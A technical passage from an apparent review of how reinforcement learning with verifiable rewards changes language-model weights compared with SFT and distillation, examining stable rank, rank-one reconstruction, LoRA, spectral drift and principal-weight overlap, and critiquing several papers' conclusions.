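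| RLVR, DeepScaleR 1.5B | 100% | 16.1 | 6.2% | 19.6% |
| RLVR, JustRL 1.5B | 100% | 12.4 | 8.1% | 26.9% |
| RLVR, Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 100% | 17.3 | 5.8% | 20.5% |
| OPD, seven models | 100% | 7.1 to 20.3 | 4.9% to 14.1% | 19.7% to 42.9% |

Numerical rank doesn't distinguish RLVR from SFT, because both produce full-rank updates. Stable rank separates them in this small set. The share of energy in the top 16 directions barely does, at 18.5% for one SFT run and 19.6% for DeepScaleR.

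For comparison, a square matrix of independent random numbers has a stable rank of about a quarter of its width, or 384 for a 1,536 by 1,536 matrix in the 1.5B model. All the updates in the table, including those from SFT, have far lower stable ranks, so RL and SFT differ only in degree.

### Why sparse updates have full rank

A sparse update can have rank one only if the same columns change in every row that changes. Scattered changes do not fit this pattern. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, changing one weight in each row, always in a different column, gives an update of full rank while leaving 99.98% of the weights the same. If 1% of the weights changed by random amounts in random positions, each row would contain about 41 changes and the update would almost certainly have full rank. Whole reinforcement-learning runs usually change far more than 1%. One would therefore expect figures like Mukherjee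 and colleagues' from scattered changes, whatever the model learned.

Rounding can also turn a low-rank update into a full-rank one. Suppose training adds a rank-one matrix, whose entries all have magnitude 1, to a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix. The update's energy is 1,000,000, all of it in one direction with a strength of 1,000. If rounding to bf16 removes all but a random 20% of the changes, the energy falls to 200,000. The strength along the original direction falls to about 200, so that direction holds about 40,000, or 20%, of the remaining energy. The other 80% is spread over the other 999 directions. The stable rank rises from 1 to about 5, and the numerical rank rises from 1 to 1,000.

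Rounding probably isn't the only reason the energy is spread out. In this simple model, the top direction's share of the energy equals the share of changes that survive rounding. DeepScaleR changed about 22% of its bf16 weights, so a rank-one update would have kept about 22% of its energy in the top direction, but Yu and colleagues measured 6.2%. For JustRL, the predicted share is 65% and the measured share is 8.1%. Both updates therefore probably used many directions even before rounding. Measuring the 32-bit master weights would test this directly.

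### Rebuilding a model from one direction

Cai and colleagues tested whether the strongest direction is enough for reasoning. For each weight matrix, they did the following:

1. Subtract the starting weights from the trained weights to get $\Delta W$.
2. Calculate its SVD and keep only the strongest piece, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$, where $u_1$ and $v_1$ are the top output and input directions.
3. Multiply this piece by a factor $\alpha$ that makes it as large as the whole update.
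4. Add the result to the starting weights and test the model.

The tests covered models from the Qwen, Llama and GLM families, mostly with 7B to 32B weights, and several reinforcement-learning methods, including PPO, GRPO and GRPO's variant DAPO. On average, the rebuilt models kept 99.17% of the trained models' accuracy. The rebuilt version of a 4B model trained by playing a simple form of poker against itself won 62% of games against another language model, compared with 65% for the fully trained version.

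Cai and colleagues say they recover over 99% of the performance gains, but their main measure is relative accuracy, which divides the rebuilt model's accuracy by the trained model's. This can be much higher than the share of the gain that the rebuilt model keeps. If training raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, a rebuilt model that scores 79.2% has a relative accuracy of 99% and keeps 96% of the gain. If the starting model already scored 78%, the same 79.2% would keep only 60% of the gain. In one of their DAPO runs, a checkpoint a tenth of the way through training already had a relative accuracy of 87% on MATH-500.

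The next table compares training methods on MATH-500. The last two columns give relative accuracy when the rebuilt model keeps one direction per matrix or the top 90% of directions.

| Training | Average update norm | Top direction's share of the norm | One direction | Top 90% of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline distillation | 21.24 | 12.6% | 1.5% | 23.3% |
| SFT | 10.75 | 7.7% | 2.5% | 46.8% |
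| OPD | 1.46 | 10.5% | 56.4% | 89.3% |
| DPO | 0.79 | 11.4% | 62.3% | 93.3% |
| DAPO | 0.01 | 19.3% | 100% | 100% |

These shares are fractions of the update's norm. Energy is the square of the norm, so the top direction of the DAPO update, with 19.3% of the norm, has only about 3.7% of the energy.

One direction may be enough because the change in behaviour is fairly simple. When Cai and colleagues gave the starting model the first 20 tokens of the rebuilt model's answer and let it continue, its accuracy came close to the fully trained model's. Much of the gain therefore seems to depend on how an answer begins. Several of the next strongest directions also improved reasoning substantially when each was tested alone, though less than the strongest did.

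### What the rescaling does to the claim

The multiplier in the third step is

$$\alpha = \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\sigma_1} = \sqrt{\text{srank}(\Delta W)}$$

so the more an update's energy is spread out, the more the method amplifies its top direction. A share of 19.3% of the norm implies a multiplier of about 5 for DAPO, and a share of 7.7% implies about 13 for SFT. The rebuilt DAPO model has therefore moved about five times as far along this direction as training moved it.

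The result depends on the amplification. Cai and colleagues varied its strength and found that accuracy rose quickly, then levelled off, peaking when the rank-one piece had about 70% of the full update's norm. For the DAPO average, that is about three and a half times the piece's original strength. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, examined the singular values of RLVR updates and found one large value followed by a long tail that held almost all the energy. Without amplification, they write, the rank-one piece would be too small to have an effect. The experiments show that moving far enough along the top direction improves reasoning, but not that this piece, at its original strength, produced the trained model's gains.

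Rescaling also complicates the comparison with SFT. The larger a method's update, the worse it did in the one-direction test. According to the paper's table, the average SFT update was about a thousand times as large as the DAPO update, although the figure in its text is 10 to 100 times. Moving that far along any single direction might damage a model, regardless of the training method. The share of the norm in the top direction predicts the results less well, since offline distillation had the second-highest share but the lowest accuracy.

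However, amplification can't be the only reason SFT fails the test. When the rebuilt model keeps the top 90% of directions, there is almost nothing left to rescale, because the weakest tenth would hold at most a few per cent of the energy even in pure noise. Yet the SFT model had a relative accuracy of only 46.8%. Cai and colleagues found that SFT and distillation noticeably shifted the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. If the rebuilt models left out those shifts, that could explain part of the failure.

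Yu and colleagues ran a better-matched comparison of OPD and SFT. Both runs started from the same 1.5B model and learned from the same teacher. The rebuilt models kept the top 1% of the update's directions, or 16 in most matrices, rescaled to the full norm. The embeddings and output head stayed at their starting values in both cases.

| Training | Test | Starting model | Fully trained | Rebuilt |
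|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPD | AIME 2024 | 29.2% | 39.4% | 41.5% |
| OPD | AIME 2025 | 24.4% | 27.1% | 27.5% |
| SFT | AIME 2024 | 29.2% | 38.3% | 1.7% |
| SFT | AIME 2025 | 24.4% | 29.0% | 1.5% |

The rebuilt OPD model kept its full gain over the starting model, while the rebuilt SFT model fell far below its own starting point. The size of the SFT update may have caused this drop, because it was about 17 times as large as the OPD update relative to the weights. Testing the same SFT directions at the OPD update's norm would help separate the effect of an update's direction from that of its size.

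### The role of the other directions

If one direction is enough for reasoning, the rest of the update could be noise. Ye and colleagues tested this with what they call periodic rank-1 substitution. Every ten steps of GRPO, they replaced the accumulated update with its rank-1 component before continuing training. They trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, and an 8B Llama model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

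Standard GRPO reached much higher rewards during training but only slightly higher test accuracy. Ye and colleagues call this implicit reward overfitting. In their view, the other directions raise the reward on training questions without improving the model's general ability to solve such problems.

The gap could have other causes. GRPO calculates the reward from answers that the model writes before it trains on them, so memorising the questions cannot explain a higher reward during the first pass through a dataset. Differences in sampling or scoring between training and testing could produce a gap. A clearer test would compare accuracy on questions the model had trained on with accuracy on new ones, using the same settings.

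The other directions seem to matter outside maths. Ye and colleagues rebuilt several finished models from their top directions and tested how well they followed instructions, answered knowledge questions and handled safety questions. For the four models trained only with RLVR, 15 of 16 scores fell, by between 2.6 and 7.2 points. An 8B Llama model's scores rose on three of the four tests, including safety, where its score went from 45.2% to 66.1%. Its training included two SFT stages as well as GRPO, and Ye and colleagues suggest that the reconstruction removed some of the forgetting that SFT caused.

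Ye and colleagues conclude that the other directions preserve a model's wider abilities. But their test both removes those directions and amplifies the top one. Removal alone would normally bring a model closer to its starting point, where it already had many of these abilities, so the losses could come from moving too far along the top direction. Testing the top direction at its original strength would help distinguish the two explanations.

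They also give a mathematical reason why rank one matters. For a layer with input $x$ and an error signal $\delta$ at its output, the gradient from one token is $\delta x^\top$, which has rank one. But a training step adds up thousands of these gradients, and the sum can have a high rank if the inputs and error signals vary. SFT gradients have the same form, so this argument can't explain why RLVR updates are more concentrated.

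### Rank-one adapters

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tests this by limiting the rank of the update before training begins. It compared full fine-tuning with LoRA adapters of ranks from 1 to 512, trying a range of learning rates for each. In reinforcement learning on two maths datasets, an 8B Llama model reached about the same peak accuracy with rank-one adapters as with full fine-tuning. A larger experiment with an 8B Qwen3 model on harder problems gave nearly identical learning curves for full fine-tuning and for adapters of different ranks. With both methods, the model learned to write longer answers, check its work and backtrack.

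Thinking Machines had expected this because each answer supplies so little information, which they put at one bit. With about 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each in one of the experiments, the model can learn at most

$$10{,}000 \times 32 = 320{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

from the rewards. A rank-one adapter for the 8B Llama model has about 3 million trainable numbers, almost ten times as many. By the same estimate, DeepSeek-R1-Zero received about 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million answers, and Thinking Machines predict that a low-rank adapter could reproduce its training.

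The argument explains why a small adapter can have enough capacity, but it doesn't limit the rank of an update from full fine-tuning. A random number generator can produce a full-rank matrix of any practical size from a 64-bit seed, so an update can contain little information and still have full rank. The random choice of tokens in each answer also affects the gradients and can add directions to the update that are unrelated to the reward.

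A low-rank adapter can succeed even when full fine-tuning takes a high-rank route to the same result. Suppose a task only requires the sum of the two diagonal entries of a 2 by 2 matrix to rise by 2. The two entries have equal gradients, so full fine-tuning raises each by 1:

$$\Delta W_{\text{full}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{adapter}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

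The first update has rank two, with its energy split equally between two directions. A rank-one adapter can't produce that update, but it can produce the second, which solves the task just as well.

Ye and colleagues found a similar difference in a real model. They trained rank-one adapters with GRPO on a 7B Qwen2.5 model and compared them with the top directions from full fine-tuning. The overall similarity was close to zero, though it was somewhat higher for output directions than for input directions. They suggest that the output direction follows a fairly consistent error signal, while the input direction depends on context that varies from token to token.

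Small adapters can also work well outside reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in SFT on small and medium-sized datasets, though low-rank adapters fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity. That a rank-one adapter succeeds on a task is therefore weak evidence about the rank of the update that full fine-tuning would produce.

### How stable rank changes during training

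Stable rank depends on the length of training as well as the method. In *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked the stable rank of the accumulated updates in 8B Qwen3 models. It rose steadily during SFT, fell during RLVR, and stayed in a narrow, low band during OPD from the first measured checkpoint. OPD and RLVR ended with similar stable ranks even though the OPD update was substantially larger, so a small update isn't the only possible reason for a low stable rank.

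A weak but consistent signal in noisy gradients would explain the fall during RLVR. Suppose one fixed direction accounts for a share $s$ of the energy of each step, and the rest is independent noise. After $T$ steps, the energy of the fixed direction has grown in proportion to $T^2$, while that of the noise has grown only in proportion to $T$. The fixed direction's share is then approximately

$$\frac{sT}{1 + sT}$$

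With $s = 0.0001$, the top direction holds 1% of the energy after 100 steps and 9% after 1,000. The stable rank falls from about 100 to about 11, even though the process that produces each step never changes. This fits Cai and colleagues' finding that models rebuilt from one direction performed slightly worse than the full model early in training and caught up later.

Cai and colleagues also found that the top direction changed predictably enough to extrapolate. Using checkpoints from the first 40% of a DAPO run, they constructed a rank-one update that raised the average score on six tests from 46.3% to 53.3%, compared with 53.4% for the finished model. The method worked less well for GRPO, reaching 49.4%, compared with 51.5% after full training. It also uses each checkpoint's accuracy relative to the finished model, so it requires the final score and is not a forecast from early training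 alone.

Shen and colleagues tested whether a few early directions were enough for the rest of training. About 20% of the way through a run, they took the top 16 input directions $V_{16}$ of each matrix's update and restricted every later gradient $g$ to them:

$$g \leftarrow g\,V_{16}V_{16}^\top$$

OPD performed almost as well as before, while SFT got worse. The experiment did not include RLVR, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning could also continue within its early directions.

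In other experiments, using only a random 25% of the teacher's token grades in OPD hardly changed the stable rank over time. Training on answers written by the teacher also hardly changed it, so at least in this setting, OPD's low stable rank did not depend on the student writing its own training text. Mixing in the RLVR reward did change the stable rank once the teacher's signal became weak enough.

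The three main runs differed in more than their training method. SFT started from the pretrained model and ran for about 5,400 steps with a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$. RLVR and OPD both started from the finished SFT model and used a rate of $10^{-6}$, for about 1,000 and 300 steps respectively. The SFT data were also broader than the maths problems used in the other two runs. Any of these differences could affect how many directions the update uses.

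Yu and colleagues saw similar trends in a 1.5B model. The stable rank stayed between 6.2 and 6.8 throughout an OPD run, while during SFT it rose from 14.9 at step 400, the first checkpoint they measured, to 27.6. The value at step 400 is within the range of 12.4 to 17.3 that they found for finished RLVR models, so a short SFT run can have the same stable rank as reinforcement learning.

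## Whether reinforcement learning avoids the principal directions

Reinforcement learning usually disturbs the strongest directions of a model's weight matrices less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does, mostly because its updates are smaller. Random changes of the same size would leave the singular values about as stable, and rounding alone could make the updates appear to avoid the most important weights.

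Zhu and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the structure of the starting model steers reinforcement learning away from that model's principal directions, whereas SFT moves towards them. They report that RLVR barely changes the singular values, barely rotates the principal directions, and mostly changes non-principal weights. None of these findings implies the others, so each needs its own measure and check.

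### Spectral drift, rotation and principal weights

Spectral drift compares the singular values of a matrix before and after training, listed from largest to smallest:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{\|\sigma(W_+) - \sigma(W_0)\|_2}{\|\sigma(W_0)\|_2}$$

Here $W_0$ is the starting matrix, $W_+$ is the trained one, and $\sigma(\cdot)$ lists the singular values.

Principal angles measure how far the strongest directions have turned. Let $U_{0,k}$ and $U_{+,k}$ hold the top $k$ output directions before and after training. The angles $\theta_i$ between the two sets satisfy

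$$\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i\!\left(U_{0,k}^\top U_{+,k}\right)$$

and the same formula works for the input directions. If every angle is 0°, the two sets span the same space. An angle of 90° means that training has replaced one of the top directions entirely.

An update can turn a matrix's principal directions while hardly changing its singular values. In the earlier matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), adding 0.1 to one diagonal entry and subtracting 0.1 from the other turns the principal direction by 2.9°. This update is 4.5% as large as the matrix, but the singular values only change from 3 and 1 to 3.005 and 0.995, a drift of 0.22%.

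The remaining measure concerns individual weights. *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduced principal weights as a way to choose which weights to fine-tune. Keeping only the strongest $k$ pieces of the matrix's SVD gives a simplified matrix $W_0^{(k)}$, and the principal weights are those at the positions where $W_0^{(k)}$ has its largest entries. A principal weight can be small in the original matrix. In the 2 by 2 example, the strongest piece is 1.5 everywhere, although the actual weights are 2 and 1.

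Principal weights matter a lot to a model. When Liu and colleagues added random noise of size 0.01 to enough of them in a 7B Llama model, its accuracy on arithmetic fell to zero, while noise on weights selected in other ways had little effect. They also ran SFT on only the top 5% of principal weights, updating the selection during training. In an 8B Llama model, this averaged 81.8% on seven arithmetic tests, compared with 80.2% for full fine-tuning.

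Zhu and colleagues measure how many of the weights that changed are principal weights:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|M_{\text{princ}} \cap M|}{|M|}$$

where $M$ is the set of changed weights and $M_{\text{princ}}$ is the set of principal weights. If the principal set contains 10% of a matrix, the chance level is 10%, and a lower figure means that visible changes fall on principal weights less often than chance.

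### The Three-Gate Theory

Zhu and colleagues explain their findings with a Three-Gate Theory, in which a limit on KL divergence keeps each step small, the geometry of the starting model steers the step, and rounding hides the smallest changes.

The KL gate comes from how reinforcement learning improves a model. A policy-gradient step moves the model towards a reweighted version of a reference distribution $q$, such as its own current outputs:

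$$\tilde q_\beta(y \mid x) \propto q(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

The model's outputs therefore stay close to what they were before the step, whereas SFT can pull them towards a distant dataset. If the KL divergence of the step is at most $K$, the change $\Delta$ in the weights is limited to approximately

$$\|\Delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

where $\mu$ is the lowest curvature among the directions in which the step moves. Curvature measures how strongly the outputs respond to a change in the weights.

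The geometry gate depends on curvature varying between directions. The divergence is roughly half the curvature times the squared distance, so a limit of 0.005 allows a move of 0.01 where the curvature is 100 and a move of 0.1 where it is 1. Zhu and colleagues argue that this favours low-curvature directions, which leave the model's main structure intact. Measuring curvature would take too much computation for long reasoning answers, so they use principal weights as a stand-in for high-curvature regions. Finally, in the precision gate, bf16 rounds away small steps, which makes a preference for some regions look like sparsity.

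To connect small steps with stable directions, Zhu and colleagues use a theorem by Per-Åke Wedin. In words, the top $k$ directions cannot turn far if the update is weak compared with the gap between the $k$th singular value and the next one. For an update much smaller than that gap,

$$\sin\theta_{\max} \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\sigma_k(W_0) - \sigma_{k+1}(W_0)}$$

where $\|\Delta W\|_2$ is the update's largest singular value. A companion result says that no singular value can change by more than $\|\Delta W\|_2$. In the 2 by 2 example, the update's largest singular value is 0.1 and the gap is 2, so the sine of the angle is at most 0.05. That allows a turn of 2.87°, and the actual turn is 2.86°.

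Both bounds hold for any small update, including one from SFT or from random noise. They limit how far the principal directions can turn, but they don't show that an update avoids those directions. Only the KL gate is specific to reinforcement learning, and it is looser than it first appears:

- The limit depends on $\beta$. Suppose two answers are equally likely and only one earns a reward of 1. With $\beta = 1$, the target gives that answer a probability of 73%, a divergence of 0.11 from the starting odds. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target makes it almost certain, and the divergence is 0.69.
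- Many recipes set $\beta$ to zero and rely on clipping. The general bound for clipping grows with the length of the answer. For a band from 0.8 to 1.2 and 10,000 tokens, it allows a divergence of about 2,200, which is no practical limit. Zhu and colleagues get a tighter bound by assuming that the step is already small.
- The theory covers one step, but the measurements cover whole runs. In a run without a KL penalty, Zhu and colleagues found that the divergence from the starting model rose steadily.

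Adam also limits the size of each step, whatever the loss. If each weight moves by about $10^{-6}$, one step can change a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by a norm of only about 0.004, while the matrix itself has a norm of roughly 80. The same limit would apply to SFT at the same learning rate.

### Spectra of the Qwen3 models

Zhu and colleagues compared singular values and principal angles in the two stages of Klear-Reasoner, an 8B Qwen3 model trained with SFT and then RLVR. They also examined two 14B UniReason models that reached similar maths scores, one through SFT and the other through RLVR. RLVR left the singular values almost identical and rotated the top directions only slightly across all layers. SFT rotated these directions much more and changed the singular values more. Zhu and colleagues found the same stability in agents trained with reinforcement learning and in preference-trained models.

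Shen and colleagues give approximate figures for their own 8B Qwen3 runs, including one with on-policy distillation (OPD):

| Measure | SFT | OPD | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal angles in a representative layer | above 10° | about 1° | below 0.5° |
| Spectral drift | about $10^{-3}$ | about $10^{-4}$ | about $10^{-5}$ |
| Weights unchanged in bf16 | 8.1% | 51.6% | 77.2% |
| Changed weights among the smallest 30% | 31.9% | 53.6% | 73.5% |

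*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also reports smaller angles and less drift for reinforcement learning than for SFT across several models.

In the runs of Shen and colleagues, SFT had ten times the learning rate of RLVR and more than five times as many steps. Those settings alone would make the SFT update about 23 times as large as the RLVR update if each run's steps were independent noise, and 54 times as large if all the steps pointed the same way. Wedin's bound on how far the principal directions can rotate grows in proportion to the size of the update, so a gap of 20 times or more between the SFT and RLVR angles is unsurprising. The measurements therefore don't show that RLVR rotates the principal directions less than an SFT update of the same size would.

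### Drift compared with update size

A random update gives a useful baseline for drift. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, write each update in terms of the starting matrix's own singular directions:

$$P = U_0^\top\, \Delta W\, V_0$$

Entries on the diagonal of $P$ strengthen or weaken existing directions, while the other entries mix directions together. For a small update, the diagonal entries are approximately the changes in the singular values. An $n$ by $n$ matrix has $n$ diagonal entries out of $n^2$, so a random update puts about $1/n$ of its energy there, and

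$$\text{drift} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt n} \cdot \frac{\|\Delta W\|_F}{\|W_0\|_F}$$

For a width of 1,536, as in the 1.5B Qwen models, the drift should be about 2.6% of the update's relative size, even if nothing steers the update.

This can be checked with the thirteen pairs of checkpoints that Yu and colleagues measured. In the table below, size and drift are percentages of the starting weights' norm, and the principal set contains 10% of each matrix.

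| Training | Update size | Drift | Drift divided by size | Principal overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline distillation, 1.5B | 11.9% | 2.96% | 25% | 9.95% |
| SFT on DeepScaleR's answers, 1.5B | 0.828% | 0.0178% | 2.2% | 8.76% |
| SFT on JustRL's answers, 1.5B | 0.719% | 0.0142% | 2.0% | 8.49% |
| RLVR, JustRL 1.5B | 0.497% | 0.204% | 41% | 8.35% |
| OPD, Qwen3 4B teaching itself | 0.173% | 0.0028% | 1.6% | 5.70% |
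| OPD, Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.142% | 0.0032% | 2.2% | 5.34% |
| OPD from JustRL, 1.5B | 0.117% | 0.0036% | 3.1% | 5.82% |
| RLVR, DeepScaleR 1.5B | 0.073% | 0.0020% | 2.8% | 5.31% |
| OPD, MiniCPM5 1B | 0.069% | 0.0012% | 1.7% | 5.41% |
| OPD, 7B agent model | 0.063% | 0.0012% | 1.9% | 5.29% |
| OPD from DeepScaleR, 1.5B | 0.049% | 0.0014% | 2.8% | 4.98% |
| OPD, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.045% | 0.0018% | 4.1% | 4.46% |
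| RLVR, Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 0.039% | 0.0010% | 2.6% | 4.70% |

In eleven of the thirteen pairs, drift is between 1.6% and 4.1% of the update's size, close to the baseline for a random update. These eleven include both SFT runs on stored answers. DeepScaleR's drift is about a ninth of that of the SFT run trained on its answers, but its update is also about an eleventh of the size (0.073% compared with 0.828%). The sizes are pooled over a whole model while the drifts are medians over its matrices, so the ratios are approximate. Even so, there is no sign in them that reinforcement learning protects the singular values beyond making a smaller update.

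JustRL is the clearest exception to the usual contrast between reinforcement learning and SFT. Its update was smaller than that of either SFT run from the same starting model, but it produced more than ten times the drift. Its principal overlap was 8.35%, close to the SFT runs' 8.49% and 8.76%. The overlaps were also close when Yu and colleagues counted 1%, 5% or 20% of each matrix's weights as principal.

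The high drift in JustRL could come from a slight rescaling of all the weights, which would change every singular value in the same direction. Qi and colleagues found near-uniform rescaling in updates with a large diagonal part, but their survey does not include JustRL. A student trained by OPD with JustRL as its teacher had an ordinary amount of drift.

### Singular vectors in other training runs

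Before Zhu and colleagues published their theory, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) compared SFT and PPO in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* and found almost no difference in rotation. They trained an 11B Llama and a 7B Qwen2.5 model, first with SFT and then with PPO, on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Singular values changed by at most about 0.005 in either stage. The curves of principal angles for the two stages overlapped, rising from about 25–30° towards 90°.

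The matching curves are hard to interpret. Jin and colleagues kept all the singular vectors, so their angles don't isolate the strongest directions. Principal angles are also sorted from smallest to largest, so the rising curve doesn't show that weaker directions turned further. If they compared both trained models with the pretrained one, the reinforcement-learning curve would include the rotation from SFT. Their SFT learning rate of $10^{-6}$ does help the comparison, because it is typical for reinforcement learning. SFT at that rate left the singular values nearly unchanged.

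Jin and colleagues also tested whether the directions affect behaviour. They changed the values of the face cards to test the models on an unfamiliar rule. The Llama model's accuracy under the new rule peaked at 17.5% early in SFT, fell to 9.0% by the end, and recovered to 15.4% after PPO. Replacing the SFT model's singular vectors with the original ones, while keeping its singular values, restored much of the lost accuracy. Replacing the PPO model's directions with those of the SFT model lowered its accuracy from 16.2% to 10.6%. The same swap in the Qwen model lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

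Qi and colleagues likewise found that directions matter more than singular values. Across 29 training stages from eight model families, the singular values before and after each stage had a cosine similarity above 0.9999, for both SFT and reinforcement learning. Cosine similarity can't detect a uniform rescaling, so they also measured the largest change in any singular value, relative to the largest one. This was below 0.04% for reinforcement learning after SFT, below 0.3% for light SFT, and as high as 8.6% for the heaviest SFT, whose update was 29% as large as the original weights.

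They then removed the diagonal part of each update and tested the models on maths. In 24 of the 25 stages that had improved the model, the score stayed within 4.3 points of the fully trained version. The exception was the 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which lost 20.3 points. Without the diagonal part, it often got stuck reconsidering its answer and used the word "Wait" 172 times per answer instead of 46. This model is the offline distillation with unusually high drift in the table above. In most of the other stages, the diagonal part held at most about 1% of the update's energy, so there was little to remove. Removing a random part of the same size had a similarly small effect.

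Qi and colleagues conclude that the diagonal doesn't cleanly separate SFT from reinforcement learning. They also report that the two UniReason updates are nearly identical in direction and size, which is hard to reconcile with the large differences Zhu and colleagues found between the same two models. The choice of starting model probably explains the disagreement. Qi and colleagues measured both updates from the finished Qwen3-14B, while Zhu and colleagues used the pretrained Qwen3-14B-Base and found that 68.3% of its weights were unchanged in the reinforcement-learning version. So many weights would be very unlikely to match if training had started from a different model. Subtracting the wrong starting model would add the same large difference to both updates and make them look alike.

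Qi and colleagues found a large change in a singular value, 1.29%, in only one reinforcement-learning stage, and the same problem may explain it. They compared this stage's model, a web-research agent, with Qwen3-8B-Base, but Zhu and colleagues list the finished Qwen3-8B as the agent's starting point.

When reinforcement learning follows SFT, it adds little to the total update and moves the weights in a direction nearly unrelated to SFT's. In the comparisons by Qi and colleagues, its update was 0.4% to 17% as large as the combined update. Of the twelve later stages, six slightly reversed the mixing of directions that SFT had introduced, three slightly continued it, and three had an effect indistinguishable from chance. The reversals, though small, fit the recovery that Jin and colleagues saw in the card game.

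### Principal weights and rounding

Zhu and colleagues found that the weights changed by RLVR overlapped with principal weights less than expected by chance. They attribute the overrepresentation of small weights among the changed ones to rounding, but interpret the low overlap as evidence that updates are steered away from principal weights. When they removed small weights from the principal set to separate the two effects, the overlap fell further.

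That fall doesn't rule out rounding as an explanation. Removing the small weights leaves only large ones, which are the least likely to change visibly in bf16. Even before this step, principal weights tend to be larger than others. The mask sizes that Zhu and colleagues used in a 1.5B model imply that 48% of principal weights were in the low-magnitude group, compared with 69% of other weights.

To estimate how low the overlap would be if rounding were the only cause, suppose the starting weights follow a normal distribution and every weight, principal or not, moves by a random amount of the same typical size. This typical size is set to match the share of weights that changed in each of six runs, all started from the same 1.5B model. Assume the top tenth of the singular directions hold 30% of the matrix's energy, about the share in a square matrix of random numbers. After rounding to bf16,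 the changed weights would overlap with the principal 10% as follows:

| Training | Weights changed | Overlap predicted from rounding | Overlap observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPD from DeepScaleR | 17.0% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| RLVR, DeepScaleR | 22.1% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| OPD from JustRL | 30.2% | 5.6% | 5.8% |
| RLVR, JustRL | 65.3% | 7.8% | 8.4% |
| SFT on JustRL's answers | 71.0% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| SFT on DeepScaleR's answers | 73.4% | 8.4% | 8.8% |

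Rounding predicts roughly the observed overlap in all six runs, including the rise from about 5% for sparse updates to more than 8% for dense ones. How closely the two agree depends on how much energy the top directions are assumed to hold. The prediction for DeepScaleR would be 6.9% if they held 20% of the energy and 3.8% if they held 40%. The same assumptions put about 39% of DeepScaleR's changed weights among the smallest tenth, whereas Yu and colleagues found 29.7%, so some weights must typically move further than others. But an overlap of 5% is not, by itself, evidence that anything keeps reinforcement learning away from principal weights.

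The figures also do not support the claim that ordinary SFT targets principal weights. Both SFT runs fell below the 10% chance level, and offline distillation was almost exactly at it. The experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that SFT works well when it can change only principal weights, but not that it favors them when it can change every weight.

The overlap measure also stays near chance when an update changes most of the weights. In the SFT run of Shen and colleagues, about 93% of the weights in the analysed matrices changed, so at most $30/93$, or about 32%, of the changed weights could be among the smallest 30%. The observed overlap was 31.9%, barely above the chance level of 30%, even though almost every small weight had changed. Comparing how often principal and non-principal weights of the same size change would avoid this problem and remove most of the effect of rounding.

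### Rotating the weights without changing the model

For a causal test, Zhu and colleagues altered the weights of a 4B Qwen3 model in a way that left its outputs the same. Each attention head has a value matrix $W_v$ and an output matrix $W_o$, which act one after the other. Multiplying both by the same rotation $R$ cancels out, because $RR^\top$ is the identity:

$$(W_v R)(W_o R)^\top = W_v R R^\top W_o^\top = W_v W_o^\top$$

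They rotated these two matrices in layers 20 and 25, and also shuffled the attention heads in layer 20. Then they trained the altered model with reinforcement learning and compared the positions of the changed weights with those from a run on the original model. The overlap fell to chance in the altered layers, but in the untouched layers it stayed as high as it is between two ordinary runs.

The result shows that the starting weights determine much of where visible changes occur. Training data and rewards can't explain the shared positions, since neither changed. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model's geometry causes the bias, but the rotation altered several things at once.

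Rotation changes the size of individual weights. For example, rotating a pair of weights in a head, 0.020 and 0.001, by 45° gives about 0.013 and 0.015. The small weight, which would have changed easily in bf16, is gone, and the small weights are now in other positions. Two runs that updated the same positions only because of rounding would therefore also lose their overlap.

Adam would cause a similar effect because it scales the step for each weight separately. Rotating the weights would rotate the update with them under plain gradient descent, but Adam's update also depends on which coordinates store the weights. The singular values, by contrast, stay the same after the rotation, and the singular vectors rotate with the matrix.

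Shuffling heads moves weights to different rows or columns, so even if training changes the same weights, a comparison by position finds little overlap unless the shuffle is undone first. Zhu and colleagues don't describe undoing it. Layer 25 doesn't have this problem because they rotated it without shuffling.

Undoing the rotation before comparing the runs would help, provided the comparison used the 32-bit updates. If the updates from the altered and original models then pointed in the same directions, the structure of the layer would matter more than the size of its individual weights.

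### Training only selected weights

If reinforcement learning works by changing non-principal weights, it should still succeed when the principal weights are frozen. Zhu and colleagues tested this by training only a preselected set of weights in a 1.5B model and averaging the scores over MATH500 and three competition sets.

| Weights free to change | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
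|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Low-magnitude | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Non-principal or low-magnitude | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Training only the principal weights gave the lowest score at both points. It also moved the model's outputs away from the starting model's more slowly, as measured by KL divergence. The set that combined non-principal and low-magnitude weights followed the full run most closely on that measure.

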